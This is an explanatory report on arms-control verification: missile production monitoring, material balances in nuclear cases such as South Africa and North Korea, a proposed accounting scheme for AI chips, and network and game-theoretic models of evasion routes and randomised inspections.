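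Factory monitoring and confinement rules support each other. Monitoring prevents the evader from adding missiles through its normal production line, and confinement makes it risky to use missiles from any other source. The Office of Technology Assessment thought monitoring production or final assembly probably offered the best chance of deterring or detecting a hidden stockpile.

An evader might respond by building a secret factory. Missiles from it would lack valid serial numbers, so inspectors who checked the numbers before flight tests could prevent the evader from testing them. Experts disagreed about how much this mattered, and each group claimed that its view was the consensus. Some thought the Soviet Union would never deploy missiles from an untested production line, while others thought test-firing the rocket stages on a ground stand would be enough.

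### How large a hidden force could be

The most detailed public estimates come from a secret American intelligence paper that Reagan received in January 1987, now printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. The paper estimated what the Soviet Union could hide after the elimination of all ballistic missiles by 1996, a proposal more radical than either treaty.

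For road-mobile missiles, the analysts thought it prudent to plan for a hidden force of 100 to 200 launchers, possibly with three warheads per missile. They expected to notice some activity around such a force but doubted that they could confidently identify it as an illegal deployment. For rail-mobile missiles, they reasoned that ten launchers would be hard to detect and about 100 would probably be detected, so they chose 50 as a very rough planning figure. They also thought the Soviet Union could store up to several hundred missiles at undeclared sites without much risk of discovery, even with fairly comprehensive inspections.

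These are planning assumptions, and the paper gave no evidence that such forces existed. The analysts said their work so far was insufficient to provide any confidence. They assumed a total ban, which should make a hidden missile easier to recognise, and thought missiles above a permitted number were probably harder to detect. However, they expected stored missiles to become less reliable without new production and flight tests, although the Soviet Union might recover some of the lost reliability by testing space rockets.

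Past experience gave reason for caution. American intelligence closely watched Plesetsk, a major Soviet test range, yet it tried for years to find out whether the Soviet Union was keeping about 50 SS-16 missiles there and never reached a satisfactory answer.

The SS-20 caused a larger dispute. The 1987 paper estimated that about 175 to 525 SS-20s were not on launchers. The disagreement became public after the Soviet Union declared about 650 in total. A newspaper article in the CIA's file reported that the State Department and the CIA had expected 550 to 600 and then raised their estimate to 700. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200, and a draft joint estimate gave 950. Part of the higher figure came from assuming that the Soviet Union had at least one reload missile for every launcher.

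Helms used the defence agency's figures to claim that the Soviet Union was hiding 165 to 300 SS-20s. Carlucci answered that untested missiles would soon lose their military effectiveness. His reply did not settle how many there were, and the factory monitors could not settle it because they arrived in 1988, about a decade after the Soviet Union had begun deploying the missile. Any error in the starting number carries through every later total in the running account, even if monitors never miss a shipment. Factory monitoring therefore cannot reveal stocks from before an agreement.

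### Whether a hidden force would have mattered

Under the planning figures of 50 rail launchers with ten warheads each, an evader would gain 500 warheads. START's nominal limit was 6,000, and its counting rules allowed each side several thousand more on bombers. *Verifying START*, an Arms Control Association publication, argued that with such large forces only large-scale cheating would be militarily significant, and that the United States would easily detect it.

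The Office of Technology Assessment also struggled to find a good motive for cheating. Extra missiles were unlikely to let the Soviet Union destroy all American nuclear forces in a first strike, and it could already threaten American missiles in fixed silos without them. If it wanted a reserve for a sudden build-up, it could make and store extra silo-based missiles, which START was not expected to limit. That would be cheaper and easier than hiding mobile ones.

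The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XI, START I* records that Carlucci's staff considered the threat from spare missiles more severe than the intelligence agencies did, and wanted additional limits on these missiles. A condition of the Senate's approval, quoted in *Net Benefit Analysis of US/Soviet Arms Control*, required the president to compare the military significance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance.

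The sceptics of cheating had the better argument at START's force levels, but their argument depends on those levels. The same 500 warheads equal about 8 per cent of a 6,000-warhead limit and 32 per cent of the 1,550-warhead limit in New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned that small violations could matter much more after deeper cuts, and that the first treaty's monitoring rules might set a precedent for later treaties.

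In practice, the rules became looser as the limits fell. START and its monitoring ended in December 2009. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argued that the new treaty simplified verification without losing essential information. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* objected that negotiators had dropped permanent monitoring of mobile missile production, as well as START's cooperative measures, such as the open displays. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) defended the lighter system by arguing that START's elaborate rules were a response to the more dangerous circumstances of the Cold War. That argument is about how likely Russia was to cheat, so it does not answer the critics' objection, which is about how much Russia could hide if it did.

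New START expired in February 2026. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish research institute, the State Department said that year that Russia had probably exceeded the treaty's central limits more than once. Those limits also covered silo, submarine and bomber weapons, so the charge is not in itself evidence of hidden mobile missiles. The treaty's expiry ended each country's right under it to inspect the other's missiles and receive data about them. Both countries must now rely on national technical means, which can still count silos and missile submarines but have always been least reliable for missiles on the move.

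## Checking that an initial declaration leaves nothing out

The Americans depended on the initial declaration for missiles built before monitoring began at Votkinsk. An initial declaration is the first account a party gives of the items an agreement limits. It is correct if everything on it exists as described, and complete if nothing is missing from it. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the listed places and measuring what is there, but to check completeness they need evidence about items the party may have left out.

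Leaving something out of the initial declaration is often the evader's easiest option. The weapons or materials already exist, so the evader needs no secret factory and does not have to remove anything from a site that inspectors are watching. The evader also controls most of the records from before the agreement. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, asked whether a country giving up nuclear weapons might be tempted to keep enough material for a dozen bombs "just in case".

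### The material balance

The main test of completeness is a material balance, which compares the declared stock with the stock that ought to exist:

expected stock = amount produced or acquired − amount used, lost or exported

If the declared stock is smaller, either the state has hidden something or another entry in the account is wrong.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012) shows how large the second problem can be. By 2009, the US government had produced or acquired 111.7 tonnes of plutonium and removed 14.0 tonnes from the stock, including 7.8 tonnes discarded as waste and 3.4 tonnes used in war and in tests. After a small adjustment for secret transactions and rounding, 97.8 tonnes should have remained. The actual stock was 95.4 tonnes, which left 2.4 tonnes unexplained, enough for 400 weapons at roughly 6 kilograms each.

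The department thinks much of this plutonium went into waste whose plutonium content the records understated. It attributes 0.8 tonnes to waste that Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, sent to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s. The gap was 2.8 tonnes in 1994, before workers recovered 0.4 tonnes while cleaning out Rocky Flats and the Hanford production site.

The unexplained amount tends to grow with the size of a programme. The 1994 gap was 2.5 per cent of all the plutonium the United States had produced or acquired. For a country that had made only 40 kilograms, the same percentage would be one kilogram, far too little for a weapon. The error is also larger for older programmes. The department's figures are least certain for the years before 1970, when measurements were poorer and the accounts were kept without computers. Errors that always go in the same direction, such as understating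 the plutonium in waste, add up over the decades instead of cancelling out. Foreign inspectors would also have less access to records and sites than the US government had when it checked its own accounts.

Inspectors can use physical evidence to make a second estimate of plutonium production. The neutrons that make plutonium in a reactor also create long-lived radioactive atoms in its permanent parts, such as the graphite core. By measuring these atoms, inspectors can estimate how many neutrons the reactor produced over its lifetime, and therefore how much plutonium it could have made. Fetter expected an accuracy of about 10 per cent. The error would be 3 kilograms for a reactor that has made 30 kilograms, but about 10 tonnes for the American programme. Inspectors also cannot tell from this method whether the neutrons made plutonium or tritium, another material used in nuclear weapons.

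Written records can be more precise, but a state can forge them. Fetter thought that people who knew a plant intimately could invent a consistent false history for it. Laboratories can date old paper and ink, but computer files are easy to alter without leaving a trace.

### South Africa, 1991 to 1993

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. The treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). South Africa submitted its initial declaration that October, and the agency's member states asked for a check of its completeness. The declaration listed highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, but did not disclose that South Africa had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. Ten days before the inspection agreement took effect, technicians had finished melting down the weapons' uranium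 and returning it to the civilian atomic energy corporation.

Inspectors had to work out whether South Africa's pilot enrichment plant had made more enriched uranium than the country declared. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small amount of product rich in the isotope uranium-235 and a much larger amount of depleted uranium, called tails. All the uranium-235 that enters the plant should end up in either the product or the tails. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported apparent discrepancies in this balance at both of the country's enrichment plants.

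The likely cause was poor measurement of the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. The managers of the pilot plant had measured the enriched product to the standards of the time, but they thought the depleted uranium had little value and had no formal programme for checking their measurements of it. Small errors in measuring the tails matter because there is so much material. By Fetter's figures, a plant that makes 5.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium may leave 1,000 kilograms of tails containing 0.2 per cent uranium-235. If the tails actually contain 0.22 per cent, the records will be wrong by 0.2 kilograms of uranium-235, about 4 per cent of the amount in the product.

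The inspectors therefore tried another approach, which they recount in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recollections collected by PNNL, an American national laboratory. One analyst reconstructed 15 years of the plant's operation, estimated its losses, and calculated how much highly enriched uranium it could reasonably have produced. He did not know the declared amount, so he could not adjust his assumptions to match it.

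This was possible only because South Africa had kept far more records than it had to. The rules required only five years' worth, but many of the plant's records went back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors could compare production with electricity use from 1980 onwards and with the registers of uranium entering and leaving the plant. Laboratories in several countries dated samples of the records' paper and ink, and PNNL quotes an inspector who recalled that they all got the same result.

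The records also protected South Africa from a false accusation. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015), the plant made less weapon-grade uranium than expected because of operating problems. An analyst who knew only the plant's design capacity might have concluded that some uranium was missing.

On 24 March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and given them up. By September, the inspectors had made four more visits, examined many thousands of records and greatly reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration. The inspectors also audited the transfers of uranium to and from the weapons programme and found that all the highly enriched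 uranium had come back. They had still not explained the discrepancy at the second plant, which made low-enriched uranium for power stations, and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the weapons programme had received.

A material balance can show that no uranium is missing without showing what the uranium was for. South Africa's uranium account held up under rigorous checking, but the inspections did not establish that the country had built weapons. In 1992, inspectors visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert, and saw an air force building there. They reported no evidence that anyone had used the site to test nuclear devices. South Africa had never tested a device there, but it had dug two test shafts at the site in the 1970s. One inspector later said that the agency would have had to raise the question of weapons anyway, because the country had far more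 highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. The inspectors did not draw that conclusion in their 1992 report.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

North Korea's declaration of 4 May 1992 included only about 100 grams of separated plutonium, too little for a weapon. Officials said that a plant at Yongbyon had extracted it from a few damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. Samples from the plant contradicted the declared history. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes three inconsistencies.

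The first concerned dates. One isotope, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. If *t* is the time in years and the half-life of plutonium-241 is about 14.3 years, then

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 per cent one year after plutonium is separated from spent fuel, 10 per cent after two years and 16 per cent after three. Inspectors in North Korea wiped the insides of the sealed boxes in which workers had handled fresh plutonium, and the ratios in those samples suggested three processing campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

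The second inconsistency was that the plutonium and the waste contained different proportions of plutonium-240, which should have been the same if they came from the same fuel. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared them to two gloves that do not match. The third inconsistency was that the fuel had been irradiated for longer, or more intensely, than North Korea had declared, which suggested that the fuel had produced more plutonium.

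These measurements gave strong evidence that the declaration was wrong, but they did not show by how much. The extra plutonium might amount to a few tens of grams if it came from a research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from fuel that North Korea had secretly removed from its larger reactor. Albright, relying partly on intelligence, thought the total could be 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, but cautioned that such estimates may be high because no analyst wants to underestimate the danger.

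North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials accepted that this kind of explanation might account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the measurements from the boxes.

The waste could have helped to settle the question, and American satellite photographs showed two places where North Korea might be hiding it. At one, soil and landscaping covered what looked like a waste store. At the other, somebody had piled earth around the lower floor of a two-storey building, so that it appeared to have only one storey. Inspectors had visited that building in September 1992 and seen no basement, but they had no equipment for finding one.

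On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested access to both sites through a special inspection, which the agency may request when a state's information is inadequate. North Korea refused, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency was using intelligence from a third party. In March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that on 1 April the agency's board found the country in non-compliance because it had refused access. The agency said it could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms", but did not claim to have proved that any existed.

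The following year North Korea removed the fuel from its larger reactor. Inspectors had asked to select a few hundred rods from known positions, because measurements could show whether the fuel had been in the reactor since 1986 or had replaced an earlier load. North Korea refused and unloaded the reactor much faster than expected. Without knowing where each rod had been, inspectors could not reconstruct the reactor's history.

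### Why the outcomes differed

Both investigations began with numbers that did not agree. South Africa supplied records and people who could explain the discrepancy, and let inspectors go wherever they asked. North Korea provided few operating records and withdrew its earlier invitation to visit any site. The samples were enough to discredit North Korea's declaration, but inspectors needed the records and the waste to replace it with a reliable figure.

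A monitor cannot expect an evader to be as open as South Africa, however. South Africa had already dismantled its weapons and placed the uranium under inspection, so it had little to lose by helping. The case shows that an honest state can satisfy inspectors that its declaration is complete. It is much less certain that inspectors would have found 20 or 30 kilograms if South Africa had held them back and altered its records to match.

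North Korea let inspectors wipe surfaces at Yongbyon before it was obliged to, and PNNL quotes inspectors who believed that it did not realise how much the samples would reveal. Later evaders know about the technique and can try to clean a plant or keep inspectors out. If they keep inspectors out, they must still explain why they refused access, and a false history has to agree with every trace they fail to remove.

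Syria's initial chemical weapons declaration left out munitions that came to light only after a change of government. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. OPCW inspectors then spent years questioning gaps in the declaration, which Syria repeatedly amended. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors agreed to cooperate. In 2026, AFP reported dozens of undeclared munitions, which had come to light more than twelve years after the first declaration.

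### A balance for AI chips

An agreement to limit AI development could use the same method to count the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI systems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose locating the chips at a starting date, through declarations, inspections and the monitoring of factories, and then keeping track of them. They consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centres. For one country, the balance would be:

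chips expected = chips made + imports − exports − chips scrapped

Imports and exports have to include smuggled chips, which are the hardest entries to estimate.

Analysts usually measure the world's total AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The research group Epoch AI put the total above 15 million in January 2026, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put it at around 20 million by May. It has certainly grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

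An error of 1 per cent in a stock of 20 million would hide 200,000 H100-equivalents. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence, guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 would escape a determined effort to find them. The researcher stressed that nobody knows the real number. The guess can be compared with the accuracy that nuclear accountants have achieved:

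| Error | Plutonium, out of 111.7 tonnes | AI chips, out of 20 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per cent | 56 kilograms | 10,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1.1 tonnes | 200,000 |
| 2.5 per cent | 2.8 tonnes | 500,000 |
| 10 per cent | 11 tonnes | 2 million |

The upper end of MIRI's range therefore assumes monitors would account for chips about as well as the US government had accounted for its own plutonium by 1994. The lower end assumes they would do 50 times better. If the stock grows to 50 million chips before an agreement begins, keeping the uncounted chips below 500,000 will require an error of no more than 1 per cent.

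Public estimates are not meant to be that accurate. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing the company's revenue among its chip models, then dividing each model's share by an estimated price. If that price is 5 per cent too high, the count will be about 5 per cent too low. Monitors under an agreement would need factory and shipping records instead.

### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and smuggling shows how quickly such records can stop reflecting where a chip is. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. Some of the evidence came from 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. CNAS calculated that the sellers' claims implied a stock of around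 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data was probably unreliable.

More recent figures are higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. Indictments and news investigations document nearly 300,000 of these. The rest of the median estimate is an allowance for undocumented smuggling.

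Customs records are a separate check, and they also don't match. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as the way countries record goods in transit, so the gap supports other evidence of smuggling but does not measure the amount.

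These smugglers evaded export controls, which do not give American inspectors free access to Chinese data centres. Inspections in China under an agreement should find more of the chips. But smuggled chips are an obvious thing to leave out of an initial declaration, because the sellers' records place them in other countries. If China declared 300,000 of them, monitors could not tell from current estimates whether that was the full number or more than a million were missing.

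### Whether chips are easier to count than plutonium

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium, which can stick to pipes or dissolve in waste. Each chip is a separate object with a serial number, so monitors can compare a factory's list of serial numbers with the chips they find and learn exactly which ones are missing.

But serial numbers can be copied. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites reports that smugglers who expected an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached the copies to other servers. An inspector who sees only the copies will find nothing wrong. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger method, in which each chip uses a secret digital key to confirm its identity and location, but anyone who extracted the key could fake both.

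The industry's structure also helps. MIRI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Each chip model uses a fixed amount of this memory, so memory sales can provide a second count of production, much as electricity use did in South Africa. Ownership is concentrated too, with five American companies holding 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Everyone else still held the other 29 per cent, or nearly 6 million H100-equivalents in a stock of 20 million.

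Most chip records are also recent. The world stock of chips tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of those in use at the end of the year were less than a year old. By contrast, the worst gaps in the American plutonium account date from before 1970.

Scrapped chips could pose the same problem as plutonium waste. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years, so a large country will eventually retire huge numbers of chips, and an evader can report working ones as scrap. If a country says it scrapped 1 million H100-equivalents and a fifth of them still work, it has hidden 200,000. Monitors can prevent this by requiring the owner to present each dead chip before destroying it, but that won't work for chips the owner says it threw away before the agreement.

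A hidden stock of chips becomes less useful to the evader over time, as chips fail and newer models outperform them. The evader can slow the failures by leaving the chips unused, but gets nothing from them in the meantime. Hidden plutonium lasts much longer, since plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

Hidden chips leave less physical evidence than hidden plutonium. A switched-off chip emits no radiation, and chip manufacturing leaves no isotopes that an inspector could use to reconstruct past output. Most counts of AI chips also omit ordinary gaming processors, which an evader could modify for AI work. MIRI's researcher thought monitors would very likely notice anyone buying these processors in large numbers.

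How well monitors can check that a chip declaration is complete therefore depends heavily on who holds the records. If a country buys its chips abroad, monitors can compare its declaration with the manufacturer's records, which the country cannot rewrite. A country that makes its own chips controls both the factory and the records, just as North Korea controlled its plutonium production and the records of it. China buys chips abroad and also makes its own, and its domestic production is growing.

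## Finding the evader's best route by calculation

An evader can leave existing items out of its initial declaration, make new ones in a secret plant, or divert them from a declared plant. It can also combine these methods, for example by making parts in a declared plant and assembling them elsewhere. A scheme with ten steps, each of which can be completed in three ways, has 59,049 possible paths, far too many to judge one at a time. Analysts therefore draw the options as a network and calculate which path the monitor is least likely to detect.

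### From a list of schemes to a network

Each point in the network is a stage the evader can reach, such as having enough material for a weapon. Each link is one way to get from one stage to the next, with its own cost and detection probability. A chain of links from the start to a usable weapon is one evasion path.

Suppose that the links on a route have detection probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and that these are independent. The evader stays hidden only if the monitor misses every link, so the detection probability for the whole route is

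P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The evader's best route is the one with the smallest P. Computer scientists have fast methods for finding the shortest route on a road map, but distances on a map add up, while these probabilities multiply. Logarithms solve the problem by turning multiplication into addition. Analysts give each link the length

w = −ln(1 − p)

The lengths along a route then add up to −ln(1 − P), which increases with P, so the shortest route has the lowest detection probability. An unmonitored link has zero length, and a link where detection is certain has infinite length.

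Here is an example with two routes:

| Route | Detection probability of each link | Length | Detection probability of the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.105 + 0.105 + 0.357 = 0.567 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.223 + 0.223 = 0.446 | 0.36 |
| B with one link improved | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.223 + 0.693 = 0.916 | 0.60 |

The evader starts with route B, so the verification regime scores 0.36. If the monitor raises one of B's links to 0.5, route B becomes much riskier, but the evader switches to A and the score rises only to 0.43. The monitor could have achieved the same score by raising that link to about 0.29. Raising it further doesn't increase the score unless monitoring of route A also improves.

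The evader cannot avoid a link that every route shares. If both routes ended with the same extra step, and that step had a detection probability of 0.2, the overall detection probability would rise to 0.55 for A and 0.49 for B. The factory gate at Votkinsk was such a link for missiles from the Soviet Union's normal production line.

An evader may be unable to afford the safest route. Analysts can account for this by adding a penalty for cost to the length of each link, which keeps the calculation simple. But they then have to guess how much extra risk the evader would accept to save money.

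### A network for hidden missiles

Edmunds and Strait, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, applied the method to an imaginary treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that limited small, single-stage missiles. They assumed that the smallest militarily significant violation was 20 per cent above the limit. The Soviet Union could keep the extra missiles at declared or secret sites, and could either flight-test the design or leave it untested. The study gave tested missiles twice the weight of untested ones.

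In the base case, the monitor tagged rocket motors at their assembly plant, watched what left the plant, checked tags at declared sites and could inspect any suspicious site. Satellites had a 0.4 chance of finding a secret motor plant, and inspectors then had a 0.5 chance of finding illegal motors there, so the overall detection probability was 0.2. Even perfect inspectors could not have raised it above 0.4, because satellites had to find the plant first.

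The evader's best route combined declared and secret plants. The evader made extra motor cases and fuel at declared plants, where nobody was monitoring them, and assembled the motors in secret. It then finished the missiles at the declared plant and hid them at secret sites. Testing carried no risk, because tests of lawful missiles also showed that the production lines making parts for the illegal ones worked. The chance of staying hidden was 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.576.

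Edmunds and Strait then added monitoring measures and recalculated the best route each time:

| Added monitoring | Chance of hiding missiles at secret sites | Evader's response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 | |
| Tags on motor cases and exit checks at their factory | 0.457 | Makes motor cases in secret |
| The same, plus checks on what enters the motor assembly plant | 0.457 | No further change |
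| Exit checks at final missile assembly | 0.448 | Assembles missiles in secret |
| Tags and exit checks for motor cases, plus exit checks at final assembly | 0.355 | Does both in secret |
| Tags on fuel and monitoring of the amount produced | 0.461 | Keeps the original route |
| All of these | 0.284 | Makes everything except the fuel in secret |

The entry checks at the motor assembly plant added nothing, because the evader was already assembling its motors elsewhere. An analyst who had studied only that plant would have counted the checks as an improvement, since they made cheating there harder. The exit checks at the final assembly plant helped less than they seemed to. They cut the evader's chance of staying hidden there from 0.9 to 0.6, but the evader moved to a secret site, where its chance was 0.7.

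Edmunds and Strait compared regimes by adding the weighted chances for all four combinations of storage and testing. The total fell from 2.81 to 1.39 when they applied every measure. Adding the chances is questionable, since an evader needs only one kind of hidden missile, but it does not affect this comparison because all four fell in the same proportion.

All the probabilities in the example were invented. Edmunds and Strait recommended running the calculation separately for each opinion when experts disagree about the real probabilities. They also left cost and intrusiveness to human judgment, so the network alone cannot show which measures are worth having.

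### How the IAEA analyses acquisition paths

The IAEA uses a related method to plan real inspections. In the 1980s, it studied how a state might divert nuclear material from a declared plant or misuse the plant, and drew up lists of checks for each type of plant. The agency later missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, and began to consider each state's nuclear activities as a whole, an approach it calls the state-level concept.

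The IAEA (2014) defines acquisition path analysis as a structured way to examine the technically plausible paths by which a state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon. The analysis does not cover building the weapon. A state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor, for example, might divert uranium from the plant, shape it into targets at a secret site, irradiate the targets in the reactor to make plutonium, and separate the plutonium at another secret plant. The agency sets an objective for detecting each of these four steps and chooses its inspections to meet those objectives.

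Bytchkov and Cooley write in *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper from a dialogue between Russian and American experts, that a path counts as plausible if it would give the state enough material for a bomb within five years. The agency gives some paths more attention than others, based on how long each would take and how many paths a given objective would cover. This favours the steps that several paths share. By the end of 2019, the agency had written inspection approaches for 132 states.

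Governments have argued about the state-level concept for years. The Carnegie Endowment (2014), a Washington think tank, reported that Russia in particular had questioned since 2012 whether information from other countries would bias inspections. The IAEA answered that path analysis does not involve judging a state's intentions and that most of the agency's information comes from states themselves and its own inspections.

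That answer deals with only part of the objection. Bytchkov and Cooley point out that the results depend on a team of agency staff's estimates of a state's technical abilities and of how long it would need to acquire missing ones. Under the five-year rule, a team that thinks a path would take four and a half years will plan inspections for it, while a team that thinks it would take five and a half may leave it out. Outsiders cannot check such decisions, because the inspection approaches are internal documents that even the inspected state does not see.

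The agency has tried to make the work more consistent. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies the same goals for covering paths in every state and calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of inspections. This should reduce differences between teams, but the software still relies on their estimates. Russia remains unconvinced by the state-level approaches. Its delegate told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they are "merely an experiment" until the agency's board has considered a full report on them (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*).

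### Why inspections should be random

A shortest-path calculation assumes that the monitor's measures stay in place while the evader chooses a route. But inspectors can move, and the evader tries to predict where they will go. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) treats this as a game in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as items leaving an assembly line or seismic signals under a test ban.

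The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The evader can cheat at most once, and sees whether the inspector came in the first period. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the evader complies throughout. The evader gets the opposite score in each case.

| | Evader waits in period 1 | Evader cheats in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector comes in period 1 | −1 | +1 |
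| Inspector saves the inspection | 0 | −1 |

The score in the top left is −1 because the inspector has no inspections left and the evader can cheat safely in the second period. The score below it is 0 because the evader knows an inspection is coming and complies.

The inspector does best by choosing at random when to inspect, because the evader can exploit any fixed plan. If the inspector always comes in the first period, the evader waits, and if the inspector always saves the inspection, the evader cheats immediately. The inspector scores −1 in both cases. Suppose instead that the inspector comes in the first period with probability *x*. The inspector's average score is −*x* if the evader waits and 2*x* − 1 if it cheats. These are equal when *x* is 1/3, which gives an average of −1/3 whatever the evader does in the first period. With any other value of *x*, the evader could choose an option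 that gives the inspector an average below −1/3.

The inspector saves the inspection more often than not, because an unused inspection deters cheating. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, also describe a version in which deterrence is impossible because the evader must act at some point. The inspector should then choose each period with equal probability. For example, three inspections spread at random over 12 months would catch a single violation a quarter of the time.

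Inspectors usually do not know whether they have already missed a violation. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) extended Dresher's game to an evader who may cheat several times, and found that knowing about past violations would make no difference to the inspector. The inspector's best probabilities of inspecting depend on the penalty for being caught and on how many periods and inspections remain, but not on how often the evader has cheated or intends to. Other mathematicians adapted the games to further problems. For example, Avenhaus and Canty studied cases in which it matters how soon the inspector detects a violation.

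In the 1960s, Michael Maschler showed that the inspector can gain by announcing the inspection probabilities in advance and committing to them. According to von Stengel, the evader then complies as long as any inspections remain. In the two-period game above, this raises the chance of compliance in both periods from 4/9 to 2/3. The inspector must still keep the actual dates secret. Maschler's result suggests that the IAEA could publish more about how it distributes inspections without helping evaders, provided that its plan has no gaps that publication would reveal.

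Randomness also helps a monitor that has to cover several routes. In the example of routes A and B, with detection probabilities of 0.43 and 0.36, suppose that one inspection team can raise either probability to 0.60. If the evader knows that the team is always on B, it uses A and faces a 0.43 risk of detection. If the monitor assigns the team at random, to B 59 per cent of the time and to A the rest, the risk is about 0.50 on both routes. Random assignment raises the evader's risk because it must choose a route without knowing where the team is.

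Researchers at the Jülich research centre in Germany and their colleagues combined the network and the game for nuclear inspections in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* (Listner, Canty et al.). They grade each link from 0 to 3 for difficulty, time and cost, and use software to list every plausible path. The state can then choose any path or comply, while the inspectors choose which steps to look for. The software calculates a pair of strategies such that neither side would gain by changing only its own. Unlike the basic shortest-path method, this accounts for false alarms and for an evader that would accept more risk for an easier path.

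### Where the calculation breaks down

The least reliable inputs are the detection probabilities for secret sites. Listner and colleagues describe estimating these as an unsolved task. Inspectors have good models for declared plants, but a secret plant could be anywhere and nobody knows which clue would reveal it. The simplest of the four methods they considered assumes that a full set of measures detects secret plants as reliably as declared ones, 90 per cent of the time. Listner and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is almost impossible to validate.

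Another method of estimating detection probabilities is to count past successes and failures, but few violations are known, and failures are undercounted because undiscovered violations do not enter the record. A third method is to update an initial estimate as evidence arrives. To avoid discrimination, inspectors would have to start with the same estimate for every state, which Listner and colleagues say hardly reflects reality. The IAEA (2018) listed the ability to determine detection probabilities among the capabilities it most needed.

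Small errors in the estimates can change which route is best for the evader. If one of B's links has a detection probability of 0.3 instead of 0.2, route B's overall detection probability rises to 0.44 and A becomes the best route. A monitor that trusted the original estimate would spend its money on the wrong route.

The formula also assumes that the links are independent, but they can be related, like the obstacles to a secret nuclear test. If the monitor watches both links of route B with one satellite that either sees both activities or misses both, the detection probability for the route is 0.2, not 0.36. The formula can also underestimate the chance of detection, because analysts may recognise a violation from two clues together that would mean little separately.

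Edmunds and Strait handled some of these connections by drawing the same step more than once. For example, an evader that used a secret fuel plant had to test an illegal motor, so their network had separate motor assembly steps for secret and declared fuel. This works for a few connections, but if ten earlier choices with two options each all affect a later step, the network may need 1,024 versions of that step.

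A route that nobody has listed is a more serious problem, because leaving it out has the same effect as assuming that the monitor would certainly detect it. Adding a route can never raise a regime's score, since the evader can ignore it. Even if every probability is correct, an incomplete network can therefore make the regime look better than it is, but never worse. In 1958, a calculation would have ignored large cavities because Bethe had concluded that they did not muffle explosions. The IAEA's studies in the 1980s looked for routes through declared plants, but Iraq built its secret programme outside them.

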